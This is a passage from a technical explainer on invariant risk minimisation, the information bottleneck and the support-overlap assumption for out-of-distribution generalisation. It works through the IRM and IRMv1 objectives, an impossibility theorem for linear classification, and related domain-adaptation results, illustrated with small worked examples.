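# Information bottleneck approaches to invariant risk minimisation and the support-overlap assumption

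## Background: several environments, invariance and compression

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model on data from several sources so that it keeps working when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method and proved a guarantee for linear regression, but IRM does badly on many classification tasks. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) tried to fix this by adding the information bottleneck, an older idea that favours representations that compress the input. The paper's guarantee for classification requires the stable features at test time to stay within the range covered in training. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) argues that this condition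 is stronger than necessary and that the modified method can still learn the wrong features.

### Environments, risk and the worst case

The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then labels a cow on a sandy beach as a camel. The landscape did predict the label in the training photographs, so the training itself did not fail.

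Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping data from different places apart. For example, cows might stand on pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Each country is an *environment*, a setting for data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The link between pasture and the label "cow" differs between the two countries, while the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. Shape is an *invariant feature*, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and the background is a *spurious feature*, one whose relation to the label can change. Practitioners commonly shuffle all their data together before training, which hides the differences between environments that would help tell the two kinds of feature apart.

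In symbols, environment $e$ produces inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss,

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right].$$

For regression the loss $\ell$ is the squared error. For classification it is the 0-1 loss, which counts one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, so that the risk is just the error rate. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the default method in machine learning, picks the predictor with the lowest average risk over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* has a harder target, the lowest worst-case risk over a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ that also contains environments absent from training:

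$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

No method can succeed if $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ includes every possible environment. For any binary classifier $f$ that a method returns, there is an environment where every label is the opposite of $f$'s prediction, so the error rate of $f$ there is one.

Minimising the worst-case risk over the training environments does little to solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild regularity conditions, a predictor that minimises the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the cow pictures leaves the pasture in them, so the predictor can still rely on it.

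### Structural equations and the linear set-up

The limits on $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ come from causal modelling. A *structural equation model* has one assignment for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and independent noise. No variable may cause itself through a loop. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the others unchanged, which produces a new joint distribution and therefore a new environment.

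Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with two inputs:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ gives different results depending on the inputs it uses:

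| Inputs | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2=10$ | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Training error is much lower when the regression uses $X_2$, so ERM will put most of its weight there. But if an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the third regression predicts a value above 900,000, while $Y$, which does not depend on $X_2$, does not change. The regression on $X_1$ alone is unaffected. It is the only one of the three whose coefficient is the same in both environments, and the only linear rule whose worst-case risk is finite.

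Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if it creates no loops, leaves the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of the noise in $Y$ within a finite range. For classification, Deng and Jia require that both the whole distribution of the label given the invariant features and the way the features produce the input stay fixed. Everything else may change, including the distribution of the invariant features.

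In a photograph, no single pixel is "shape" or "background". The linear set-up behind most of the later theorems imitates this by hiding the features. There are $m$ latent invariant features $Z_{inv}$ and $o$ latent spurious features $Z_{spu}$, and the learner sees only a mixture of them,

$$X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}),$$

where $S$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $d = m + o$ rows and columns. In the regression version the label is

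$$Y^e \leftarrow w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e .$$

The coefficients $w^*_{inv}$ are the same in every environment. The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero, is independent of $Z^e_{inv}$, and has variance at most $\sigma^2_{sup}$. It may be correlated with the spurious features, which is why $X_2$ is so predictive in the example. In the classification version, the label depends on which side of the *labelling hyperplane* $w^*_{inv} \cdot z = 0$ the invariant features lie on, and noise flips it with a fixed probability $q$ below one half.

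Because $S$ is invertible, one can write any linear function of the input as $\tilde w_{inv} \cdot Z_{inv} + \tilde w_{spu} \cdot Z_{spu}$. A predictor relies on spurious features when $\tilde w_{spu}$ is not zero. The learner cannot check this directly because it has access to neither $S$ nor the features.

### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM splits the predictor in two. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (The literature says "classifier" for this last step even in regression.) With the training environments numbered from 1 to $n$, the objective is

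$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^{i}(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{i}(w\circ\Phi) = \min_{u} R^{i}(u\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

Without the constraint this is ERM. For a fixed $\Phi$, the constraint holds if a single $w$ is among the best classifiers for each training environment taken separately. With the squared error or the cross-entropy loss, this means that the expected label, given the value of the representation, is the same in every environment where that value occurs. The constraint is weaker with the 0-1 loss, because many classifiers can tie for the lowest error rate.

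In the example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ passes the invariance test because the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. One that keeps only $X_2$ fails because the best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that maps every input to zero also passes, since every classifier is then equally good. The objective has to rule it out, and does so because always predicting zero gives errors of 20 and 40, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$.

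Solving this problem as written is expensive, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a penalty. The obvious choice is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, but it behaves badly. If the representation shrinks $X_2$ almost to nothing, the best classifier compensates with an enormous coefficient, so the penalty jumps at the very point where the weight on $X_2$ reaches zero. The gradient of the risk has no such jump. There is also a loophole to close, since one can scale $\Phi$ down and $w$ up without changing any prediction, and this drives the penalty towards zero for free. Fixing $w$ at the number 1 removes the loophole and leaves the practical version, IRMv1:

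$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

The representation is now the whole predictor. The gradient measures how much rescaling the output could reduce the risk in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of the penalty on this possible reduction.

For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the example, the gradient works out as

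$$2\left[\sigma^2(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2\right].$$

In one environment, many pairs $(a, b)$ make this zero. It is zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b^2$ and the bracket that multiplies $\sigma^2$ are both zero. That leaves $b = 0$ with $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The risk term is smaller at $a = 1$, so two environments are enough here to find the causal rule.

The penalised problem is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts, and a finite $\lambda$ enforces invariance only approximately. The classification theorems of Ahuja and colleagues concern the 0-1 loss, but this loss has no useful gradient, so classification experiments use a smooth loss such as the cross-entropy.

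### The guarantee for linear regression

The main theoretical result of the 2019 IRM paper concerns the constrained objective, not IRMv1. Ahuja and colleagues restate it with four conditions: the data follow the linear regression set-up above, the representation is not identically zero, there are more than $2d$ training environments, and they lie in *linear general position*. Under these conditions, every solution of IRM solves the worst-case problem, with a risk of at most $\sigma^2_{sup}$ in every environment of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$.

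Linear general position is a requirement of diversity. Two random halves of one dataset are not two environments in any useful sense, as they have the same distribution. For a representation of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent directions of the input), the condition is that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e], \qquad e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr},$$

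span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The original theorem asks for roughly $d - r + d/r$ environments. This number is largest at $r = 1$, where it equals $2d - 1$, so more than $2d$ environments cover every rank. Given enough environments, the second-moment matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, which means that randomly chosen ones would almost surely satisfy it.

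To prove this, let $v$ be the vector of coefficients that IRM returns, and $v^*$ the vector that computes $w^*_{inv} \cdot Z_{inv}$ from the input. Set $x = v - v^*$ in the expression above and call the resulting vectors $q_e$. The invariance constraint for squared error is equivalent to $\Phi q_e = 0$ in every training environment, so all the $q_e$ lie in the null space of $\Phi$, which has $d - r$ dimensions. If $v$ differed from $v^*$, general position would make the $q_e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. So $v = v^*$, and the predictor puts no weight on the spurious features.

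The drawback is that the theorem requires many environments. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, it would require more than 1,568. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic and report that two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations but could not.

### Support

The *support* of a variable is the set of values that it takes with positive probability or, for a continuous variable, positive density. For example, a single invariant feature might have support from 1 to 2 in the first training environment and from 4 to 6 in the second. The union of the training supports is then these two intervals. A test environment whose values all fall between 5 and 6 stays inside that union, even though its distribution differs from both training distributions, while one that produces the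 value 3 falls outside it.

Two features can each be within their training support while their combination is outside it. Suppose that the training photographs contained only cows on grass and camels on sand. In a photograph of a cow on sand, the shape and the background each appeared in training, but never together. Requiring support overlap for the joint features is therefore stronger than requiring it for both the invariant features and the spurious features separately.

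The regression guarantee requires no overlap of any kind. Linear general position restricts only averages of products, and Ahuja and colleagues show that variables confined to a bounded region can produce suitable averages. The training data may therefore come from a small region while the test data lie far outside it. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the union of the training supports. Linearity is very strong prior knowledge, because someone who knows a line's slope and height exactly over a short stretch knows the line everywhere. A class label carries much less information than a number, since it shows only which side of the boundary a point lies on. For classification, Ahuja and colleagues therefore assume *support overlap*, the condition that every value of the invariant features at test time lies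 in the union of their training supports.

### Entropy, mutual information and the information bottleneck

The other ingredient comes from information theory. The *entropy* of a discrete variable $T$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. *Mutual information* measures how much the uncertainty about one variable falls when one learns another,

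$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X),$$

where $H(T \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains in $T$, on average, once $X$ is known. Let $X$ be the toss of a fair coin and $T$ a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. The report on its own has an entropy of one bit. For someone who saw the toss, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the report remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A perfect report would bring it to one bit, and a report that ignored the coin would bring it to zero.

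Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used mutual information to define what is relevant in a signal. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript of it, yet for someone who cares only about the words the transcript loses nothing. Relevance thus depends on a second variable $Y$, here the words. The *information bottleneck* looks for a compressed version $T$ of the input $X$ that minimises

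$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalises the information $T$ keeps about the input, and the second rewards the information $T$ carries about $Y$. At $\beta = 0$ the best choice is to map every input to the same point, and as $\beta$ grows, the best $T$ retains more detail.

Suppose the input is two independent fair coins, $A$ and $B$, and the label is $A$. Keeping both coins uses two bits and gives one bit of information about the label, for a score of $2 - \beta$. Keeping only $A$ gives the same information about the label with one bit fewer, for a score of $1 - \beta$. Keeping only $B$ scores 1, and keeping nothing scores 0. For any $\beta$ above 1, keeping $A$ and dropping $B$ therefore gives the lowest score, which is the best. However, the objective does not refer to environments. It removes information that is redundant for predicting the label, and whether that information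 is also unstable across environments depends on the data.

Ahuja and colleagues measure compression by the entropy of the representation and not by its mutual information with the input. Tishby and colleagues had warned that the two quantities differ and that the entropy is normally not the one to minimise. Their compressed version may be random, though, with the same input going sometimes to one codeword and sometimes to another. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, isolate the difference: it is exactly $H(T \mid X)$, the noise in the mapping from input to representation. The representations in IRM are ordinary functions and contain no such noise. Once $X$ is known, $\Phi(X)$ is known too, and so, as Deng and Jia write it out,

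$$I(X;\Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)) - H(\Phi(X) \mid X) = H(\Phi(X)).$$

For a discrete input, then, the representation with the lowest entropy is also the one that shares the least information with the input.

For continuous inputs, the counterpart of entropy is differential entropy, which can be negative and has no lower limit. Halving every output of a representation loses no information but lowers the differential entropy by one bit, and the halving can be repeated indefinitely. Ahuja and colleagues add a small amount of independent noise to the output, which gives the entropy a lower bound.

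## The case that classifiers need support overlap

Support overlap is awkward to assume because OOD generalisation is meant to handle conditions that were absent from training. Ahuja and colleagues defend the assumption with an impossibility theorem. In their model of classification, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest worst-case error if the invariant features can take any new value at test time. The theorem covers ERM, IRM and any other deterministic method. It does not depend on spurious features, and it holds even for a learner that sees the invariant features directly.

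### The classification model

In each environment $e$, the label is

$$Y^e \leftarrow I(w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}) \oplus N^e, \qquad N^e \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q), \quad q < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The function $I$ equals 1 if its argument is zero or more, and 0 otherwise, so the true class depends only on which side of the labelling hyperplane the invariant features lie. The vector $w^*_{inv}$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane and has length one, since only its direction matters. The noise $N^e$ equals 1 with probability $q$, in which case $\oplus$ (exclusive or) flips the label. The probability $q$ is the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of all the features. As before, the learner receives only the mixture $X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu})$.

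Because the noise is independent, someone who knows the invariant features learns nothing more about the label from the spurious ones. Ahuja and colleagues call such invariant features *fully informative*, and argue that most human-labelled datasets have them. A person who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal and ignores the pasture. They make an exception for blurred photographs, where the person may rely on the background and the invariant features are only *partially informative*.

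A classifier that recovers the invariant features and applies the true hyperplane is wrong with probability $q$ in every environment. No classifier can do better in any of them, because nothing in the input predicts the noise, so the lowest possible worst-case error is $q$. If the features may have any distribution, only the true labelling rule achieves this error. When another classifier disagrees with the rule at even one input, the model allows an environment that always produces that input, and the classifier's error there is $1-q$, which is 90% instead of 10% if $q = 0.1$.

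### Three overlap conditions

Let $\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv}$, $\mathcal{Z}^e_{spu}$ and $\mathcal{Z}^e$ be the supports, in environment $e$, of the invariant features, the spurious features and the two together. Each condition limits the environments in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$:

| Overlap of | Requirement for every $e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}$ |
|---|---|
| Invariant features | $\mathcal{Z}^e_{inv} \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'}_{inv}$ |
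| Spurious features | $\mathcal{Z}^e_{spu} \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'}_{spu}$ |
| Joint features | $\mathcal{Z}^e \subseteq \bigcup_{e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \mathcal{Z}^{e'}$ |

Joint overlap implies the other two conditions, but they do not imply joint overlap, as the cow on sand showed.

All three conditions allow frequencies to change and forbid only new values. If 99% of the cows in the training photographs are adults and 1% are calves, a test environment with only calves still satisfies overlap of the invariant features. A test environment that includes a breed whose body shape appears in no training photograph violates it.

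Requiring overlap of the invariant features is a milder restriction than it may sound, because it places no limit on the spurious features. A test photograph may show a cow on a background that never appeared in the training data.

### Four training points

The difficulty arises even with two invariant features, no spurious features and no noise. The training points are $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ in class 1, and $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ in class 0. The true normal is $(1,0)$, so the class depends on the sign of the first coordinate. The table gives the score $w \cdot z$ for this normal and two others. A point is assigned to class 1 if its score is zero or more, and to class 0 otherwise.

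| Point | True class | Score with $(1,0)$ | Score with $(1,0.4)$ | Score with $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| $(2,-1)$ | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| $(-2,1)$ | 0 | −2 | −1.6 | −1 |
| $(-2,-1)$ | 0 | −2 | −2.4 | −3 |
| Test point $(1,-3)$ | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −2 |

All three normals classify the training points correctly, but only the true one classifies $(1,-3)$ correctly. Every normal $(1,t)$ with $t$ between −2 and 2 fits the training data, a range of directions about 127 degrees wide. Adding samples or environments does not narrow this range if they contain only the same four points, in whatever proportions.

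A sensible rule for choosing among the candidates can still give the wrong one. A support vector machine, for example, returns the hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points, which here has normal $(1,0)$, the right answer. But if the true normal had been $(1,1)$, the training data would have been the same, so the machine would still have returned $(1,0)$ and mislabelled $(1,-3)$, which would then belong to class 0.

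Ahuja and colleagues assume that no component of the true normal is zero, since they can count a feature with zero weight as spurious. The normal $(1,0)$ violates this assumption, but the ambiguity remains if we exclude that normal. The normals $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ both fit the four points but disagree at $(2,-3)$, where their scores are 1 and −1.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has two conditions on the invariant features in training. They must be *bounded*, which means that some number $B$ exceeds the length of every vector $z$ in the union of the training supports. They must also be *strictly separable*, which means that the margin

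$$c = \min_{z} \left| w^*_{inv} \cdot z \right|$$

over the same union is greater than zero, so that no training point lies on the labelling hyperplane or arbitrarily close to it. If both hold and every environment follows the classification model, then every deterministic algorithm fails to solve the OOD problem. For whatever classifier it returns, there is an environment in which the error exceeds $q$.

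The proof starts by tilting the hyperplane. Choose a vector $\gamma$ that is not parallel to $w^*_{inv}$ and whose length is at most $c/(2B)$. Let $y$ be $+1$ for training points on the positive side of the true hyperplane and $-1$ for those on the negative side. The product $\gamma \cdot z$ can never be larger in size than the length of $\gamma$ times the length of $z$, so at every training point

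$$y\,(w^*_{inv} + \gamma)\cdot z \;\ge\; c - \|\gamma\|\,\|z\| \;\ge\; c - \frac{c}{2} \;=\; \frac{c}{2} \;>\; 0.$$

The tilted hyperplane therefore leaves every training point on its original side. Multiplying $\gamma$ by any number between 0 and 1 gives another hyperplane that does the same, so there are infinitely many. In the four-point example, $c$ is 2 and the longest training vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, so any tilt of length up to about 0.447 is certain to fit, including the one that gives the normal $(1, 0.4)$. The normal $(1,1)$ exceeds this limit but also fits, because the inequality is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

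The true and the tilted hyperplane assign the same class to every point in the training support, and the noise flips labels at the same rate under both. Each training environment therefore has the same joint distribution of inputs and labels whichever hyperplane generates the labels, so even unlimited training data is not enough to identify the true one.

The two hyperplanes disagree elsewhere. Let $w'$ be the tilted normal, rescaled to length one. The equations $w^*_{inv} \cdot z = 1$ and $w' \cdot z = -1$ are independent, so some point $z$ satisfies both. A test environment can put all its probability on that point. If the features have to be continuous, it can spread the probability over a ball around the point, small enough that the hyperplanes disagree throughout it.

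A deterministic algorithm returns the same classifier whenever it receives the same data. That classifier can agree everywhere with at most one of the two labelling rules. If the other rule generated the data, the classifier's error is $1-q$ in some environment.

Randomising would not help the learner either. If an algorithm assigns class 1 to the disputed point with some probability, its expected errors there under the two labelling rules add up to one. At least one of them is therefore a half or more, which is above $q$.

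The proof needs at least two invariant features. With one feature, the hyperplane $w \cdot z = 0$ is the point zero. The normal can only be $+1$ or $-1$, and the training labels rule out one of these. The training data therefore determine the classifier, but only because the threshold is fixed at zero. If the threshold could move, and the training values lay between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other, any threshold between −1 and 1 would fit.

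The theorem also depends on separability, meaning an empty gap between the classes. If the two training features were instead spread evenly over a disc centred on zero, tilting the hyperplane by 10 degrees would misclassify about 5.6% of the points, and a learner with enough data would detect the error. Only the true hyperplane would then fit, and the learner could apply it at any distance from the disc. A gap between classes is plausible for many image tasks, since no animal is halfway between a cow and a camel. Boundedness is automatic for digital images because pixel values have a maximum.

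Ahuja and colleagues show that the result still holds when the spurious features carry extra information about the label, because the tilting argument uses only the invariant features. It also holds for more than two classes if a gap separates neighbouring classes, and when the mixing matrix lets one recover the invariant features but not the spurious ones.

### Why linear regression escapes

Suppose the labels at the same four points are numbers, and the true coefficients are again $(1,0)$. The labels are then 2, 2, −2 and −2. The coefficients $(1,1)$, which fitted the classes perfectly, now predict 3, 1, −1 and −3, with a squared error of 1 at every point. Any coefficients $(a,b)$ that fit exactly must satisfy $2a + b = 2$ and $2a - b = 2$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. These coefficients correctly predict 1 at $(1,-3)$, and their predictions are still correct a thousand times further out.

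The general version of this argument needs bounded training data that satisfy linear general position, which restricts only averages of products. Suppose a set of environments satisfies it and the matrices $\mathbb{E}[Z^e Z^{e\top}]$ are positive definite. Each matrix can then be written as $BB^\top$ for some matrix $B$ (unrelated to the bound above). Let $K$ be a vector whose components are independent and uniform between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$. Each component has mean zero and variance one, so $BK$ is bounded and has the required matrix of averages. Ahuja and colleagues also choose the correlation between $K$ and the noise to match. IRM then recovers the right coefficients from these bounded environments.

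The difference is partly due to the shape of the noise. In the classification model, the noise flips labels at the same rate at every distance from the hyperplane, so label frequencies carry no information about distance. In logistic regression, the probability of class 1 is instead $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot z})$, which rises with the score. With the normal $(1,0)$, this probability is about 88% at both $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, while with $(1,1)$ it is 95% and 73%. With enough data a learner could tell the two normals apart, and the four points would determine the whole vector. The impossibility therefore applies when labels reveal only a side of the boundary, which is not the case in every classification problem.

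### Earlier results on support

Researchers had studied similar questions in *domain adaptation*, where a learner has labelled data from a source distribution and, usually, unlabelled data from a target distribution whose labels it has to predict. Much of this work assumes *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the way the label depends on the input does not. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, proved that covariate shift is a weak assumption and does not remove the need for others. It also showed that reweighting the source data to resemble the target, a common practice, can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another, even when the two tasks look the same to the learner.

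The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues has the same structure, with two possible worlds behind one set of data, but its assumptions are more favourable to the learner. A single linear rule is the best classifier in every environment, yet even a learner that knows such a rule exists cannot find it from the training data.

One solution is to require sufficient support, which Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) define in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* as a source density of at least some $\epsilon > 0$ wherever the target has any density. One can then estimate the target error by weighting each source example by the ratio of the target density to the source density. This method fails without such support because parts of the target contain no source examples to weight.

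They illustrate the problem with a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1. The label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive. The source data fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target data fill the other two. The true rule and the false rule "label 1 if the first coordinate is negative" both classify all the source data correctly, but the false rule misclassifies all the target data. Unlabelled target data do not help to choose between the coordinates, because each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains.

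Here, the second coordinate is invariant and the first is spurious. Each satisfies overlap separately and only their joint support changes, so this failure differs from the one in the impossibility theorem. Ahuja and colleagues list only the invariant and spurious overlap conditions in the conference version of their paper, and this example satisfies both. Another version adds the joint overlap condition.

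The example also shows that overlap after compression is no evidence that the original features overlapped. A representation that keeps only the first coordinate has perfect overlap between source and target and no source error, but it discards the feature that matters. Johansson and colleagues therefore bound the target error by a sum of three terms: a reweighted source error, a penalty for target data in regions where the source is sparse, and the extra target error caused by information the representation discards. The learner can estimate the first two terms but not the third. An invertible representation makes the third term zero, but it cannot improve the overlap.

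Overlap is not always enough either, at least with a limited amount of data. Suppose that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. A source error of 1% then guarantees a target error of at most 2%, so any method that learns the source almost perfectly also learns the target. But *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that this guarantee may become meaningless when some source error is unavoidable. A source error of 30% would allow a target error of 60%.

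Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that knows a very simple class of classifiers, one of which is perfect on the target but perhaps not on the source. Even with the overlap just described, the number of examples that such a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David gives the bound: to have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the labelled and unlabelled examples together must number at least

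$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs. There are $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ the bound exceeds $10^{117}$ examples. This is a worst case over arbitrary labellings. Ben-David also describes a condition that avoids it, which is that the boundaries between classes run through regions with little data. The theorems of Ahuja and colleagues leave the problem of sample size aside, because they concern exact risks, as if the training data were unlimited.

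The closest parallel comes from causal inference. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) studied regression in which hidden variables may influence both the inputs and the outcome. They call a set of interventions *support-reducing* if the inputs stay within their training support, and *support-extending* if they do not. For support-reducing interventions, with some restrictions on how the hidden variables act, it is enough to identify the causal function on the training support, even if the function is nonlinear. Support-extending interventions require the further assumption that any two candidate functions that agree on the training support agree everywhere.

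Linear functions satisfy this assumption if the training data vary in every direction. Continuous functions in general do not, since two of them can agree on the support and differ outside it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if all continuous functions are candidates and the interventions extend the inputs to a new region, the excess worst-case error of any predictor can be arbitrarily large. Linear classifiers also violate the assumption in the four-point example, where the weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ agree on the training support and disagree at $(1,-3)$. The contrast between regression and classification is thus one instance of the more general rule that a learner can extrapolate only if the training support determines the function everywhere.

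The excess error can also be bounded when the training support only nearly covers the test inputs. It is at most $4\delta^2K^2$ if the slope of the function never exceeds $K$, no test input is further than $\delta$ from the training support, and every intervention cuts the link between the inputs and the hidden variables. With $K = 1$, this bound is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at a distance of 1. Christiansen and colleagues also regard data augmentation, such as rotating or recolouring training images, as a way to enlarge the support. This could help a classifier too, if the altered images fill in missing values of the invariant features.

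### What "necessary" means

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that "support overlap of invariant features is necessary". Their theorem supports this for the case where the test environments include every environment the model allows, and the training features are bounded and strictly separable. No algorithm can then guarantee an error of $q$ in all the test environments. In their slides for *Invariance Principle meets Information Bottleneck for OOD generalization*, they state more exactly that OOD generalisation is impossible if the support of the invariant features "can change arbitrarily".

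The guarantee also has to hold for every labelling hyperplane that fits the training data. A program that ignored its data and always returned $(1,0)$ would happen to be right in the four-point example, but it would be wrong if the true normal were any other that fits the data. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of success, but an algorithm can still give the correct answer in a particular case.

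It follows that the invariant features at test time must be restricted somehow in this setting, but not necessarily by support overlap. Deng and Jia later proposed a weaker restriction, which also allows a point outside the training support if every hyperplane that fits the training data gives it the same label.

In practice, a method without a guarantee may still do fairly well. Johansson and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which the source consists of plain handwritten digits and the target consists of the same kind of digits laid over colour photographs. The source support contains no full-colour images, so the inputs do not overlap at all. Earlier studies had nevertheless reached a target accuracy above 55% by training on the source alone, and above 80% by adding unlabelled target images, compared with more than 95% for training on labelled target images. The likely reason is that the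 shapes of the digits, which are the invariant features, did overlap. The benchmark therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that a lack of overlap in the raw input is weak evidence of a lack of overlap in the features that matter.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* proposes to measure the average remaining uncertainty instead of the worst case. Its measure is the entropy of the target label given everything the learner has seen, and it proves that this quantity sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. In the four-point example, suppose every direction of the true normal was equally likely before training. After training, about 65% of the directions that fit the data assign class 1 to the test point $(1,-3)$, which leaves 0.94 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as a fair coin. All of them assign class 1 to $(3,0)$, which is also outside the training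 support, so no uncertainty remains there.

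## The case that invariance alone leaves spurious features in

Support overlap of the invariant features removes the obstacle behind the impossibility theorem, but IRM can still fail. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in many classification tasks the invariance constraint does nothing to exclude spurious features, so IRM has the same solutions as ERM. They prove this for their linear model. It is less clear how much we can conclude from the proof about trained classifiers, because the proof concerns all the solutions and training returns only one.

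### Fully and partially informative features

The argument concerns fully informative invariant features. Formally, the label is then independent of the input, given those features, in every environment:

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid Z^e_{inv} \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for independence. The invariant features are only partially informative if the condition fails in at least one environment.

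Two versions of coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in artificial colours, illustrate the difference. In one, the colour depends on a label that already contains random errors, so it helps to predict those errors, and IRM did much better than ERM. In the other, the colour depends only on the digit, so it adds no information about the label beyond the digit itself, and IRM did no better than ERM.

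When colour helps to predict the labelling errors, and helps more in some environments than in others, the best classifier that uses colour also differs between environments. The IRM constraint therefore rejects it. When colour adds nothing, the best prediction from the whole image is the same as the best prediction from the digit:

$$P(Y^e = 1 \mid X^e) = P(Y^e = 1 \mid Z^e_{inv}).$$

The right-hand side is the same function in every environment, so the left-hand side is too. A representation that keeps the whole input, including colour, therefore satisfies the constraint.

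The view that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative features is plausible, but Ahuja and colleagues do not test it. They put two photographic datasets in this category, one of wild animals and one of objects on coloured backgrounds, by assuming that the labellers did not need the background. The condition would fail if labelling mistakes depended on the background, for example if people mistook cows for camels more often on sand. Many labels also do not come from someone looking at the input. For example, a loan application does not determine whether the borrower will repay, and spurious features may then carry information that the invariant ones lack. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) confine a similar assumption to *perception tasks*, where something visible determines the label, such as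 the colour of a person's hair in a photograph.

### Two bits

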